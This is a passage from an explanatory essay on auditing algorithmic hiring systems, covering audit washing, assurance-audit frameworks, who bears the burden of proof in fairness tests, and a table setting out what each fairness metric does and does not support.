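In *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024), Victor Ojewale and colleagues found a similar imbalance among audit tools. They interviewed 35 people who audit AI and examined 390 tools. Many of the tools help auditors set standards and evaluate systems, but they often do too little to support accountability. They want more tools for other stages, from discovering harms to campaigning for change.

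Rejected applicants could use a secure website to compare their experiences and find a pattern, which an employer's own toolkit would not do for them. They would probably still need a lawyer, a union or a journalist to make the employer change its system, so more software may not be the best answer to all of these problems.

### Audit washing

"Audit washing" means using a narrow test to support a broader claim. The hypothetical employer could accurately report, "For 2,000 applicants, the error rates were equal in both groups, according to our records of who was qualified." Its press office might shorten this to "an audit found no bias", and the annual report might then say "our hiring follows international principles for responsible AI". Nobody has changed a number, but the last claim also covers privacy, appeals and human oversight, which were never tested.

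A toolkit result can become misleading without any intention to deceive, because each person who passes it on tends to leave out a qualification. This happens more easily when nobody has agreed what an audit must include. One of the hiring audits published in New York was based on random numbers. The AI Verify Foundation allows companies to use its report name only if they leave the generated report unaltered. This rule stops a company from deleting bad answers, but not from choosing a flattering metric or describing the report loosely in an advertisement.

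*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) proposes stricter conditions for audits meant to reassure the public. An independent auditor with recognised training should judge the system against published criteria drawn from a specific law or standard. The auditor must reach a definite conclusion, and at least the main results should be public. An employer could then say which rule it had met, but not that an auditor had found it "ethical".

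Lam and colleagues work for BABL AI, a firm that has done audits under New York's law, so they have an interest in a larger role for auditors. They acknowledge the risk of what the accounting scholar Michael Power called a "regress of mistrust", in which people who distrust a company must trust its auditor and then need someone to check the auditor.

In their own procedure, the company runs the tests and the auditor verifies the evidence. They argue that auditors who run the tests themselves may be poor judges of their own work. This concern is fair, but they also accept that direct testing may better guard against auditors who simply approve whatever they receive. A sensible compromise would be for the auditor to verify most of the company's tests and repeat a few without warning.

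### Why partial evidence is still useful

Defenders of toolkits can reply that a principle with no test is even easier to abuse. A company can claim for years that it respects human dignity, and nobody could prove it wrong. If it claims an impact ratio of 0.85, an auditor with the data can check the figure, repeat the calculation the next year and ask about any change. Amsterdam stopped Smart Check partly because it had measured the model's results in a live pilot.

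This is a good reason to publish narrow results, and Kaye and Dixon don't propose abandoning governance tools. They point to credit scoring, which some countries have regulated since the 1970s. Those rules combine checks on the scores with ways for people to dispute them and have errors corrected, so a borrower with a mistake in her file doesn't have to rely on an average error rate.

Partial evidence can also support opposite conclusions, depending on who has to prove what. Cen and Alur compare the starting assumption in a statistical test to a legal presumption, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to overturn it. The 95% confidence interval for the invented employer's impact ratio runs from 0.69 to 0.84. Because this range includes 0.8, applicants would fail if they had to prove that the true ratio is below 0.8, and the employer would fail if it had to prove that the ratio is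 at least 0.8.

Lawmakers therefore need to decide who has the burden of proof before they require a test. It seems reasonable for the employer to bear more of it than the applicant, because the employer holds the data and can collect more, while the applicant sees only her own rejection. An employer with few applicants would then need another way to meet the burden, because its interval would be too wide.

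### Matching claims to evidence

Most exaggerated claims start from a result that supports a weaker claim. A client, journalist or regulator can use the table below to ask for the missing evidence.

| Output | What it supports | What it does not support | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact ratio of 0.76 | The system shortlisted Group B at about three-quarters of Group A's rate | "The employer broke the law" | A suitable comparison group, the employer's justification and any less discriminatory alternative |
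| Equalised-odds difference of 0 | Error rates were equal, according to the records | "The system is fair" | Proof that the records are reliable, and reasons for choosing error rates |
| No significant gap among 50 people per group | Chance could explain the measured gap | "The system has no bias" | Enough applicants to rule out a gap that matters |
| SHAP value of −0.15 for a missing certificate | The missing certificate lowered the model's score | "The rejection was justified" | A correct file, proof that the certificate matters for the job, and an appeal to someone who can reverse the decision |
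| Three of three AI Verify tests run | The software completed the tests | "The model passed" | The results, and limits that someone set in advance |
| "Yes" to the consultation check | The company has a record of a consultation | "The people affected accept the system" | Who took part, what they said and what the company changed |
| A published yearly audit | Someone calculated and disclosed the figures | "The employer is accountable" | A named manager, a duty to respond and a regulator that checks |
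| Every chosen metric within its limit | The system met those limits on the tested data | "The employer should use the system" | A comparison with other ways of hiring, an assessment of applicants' rights and the views of those affected |
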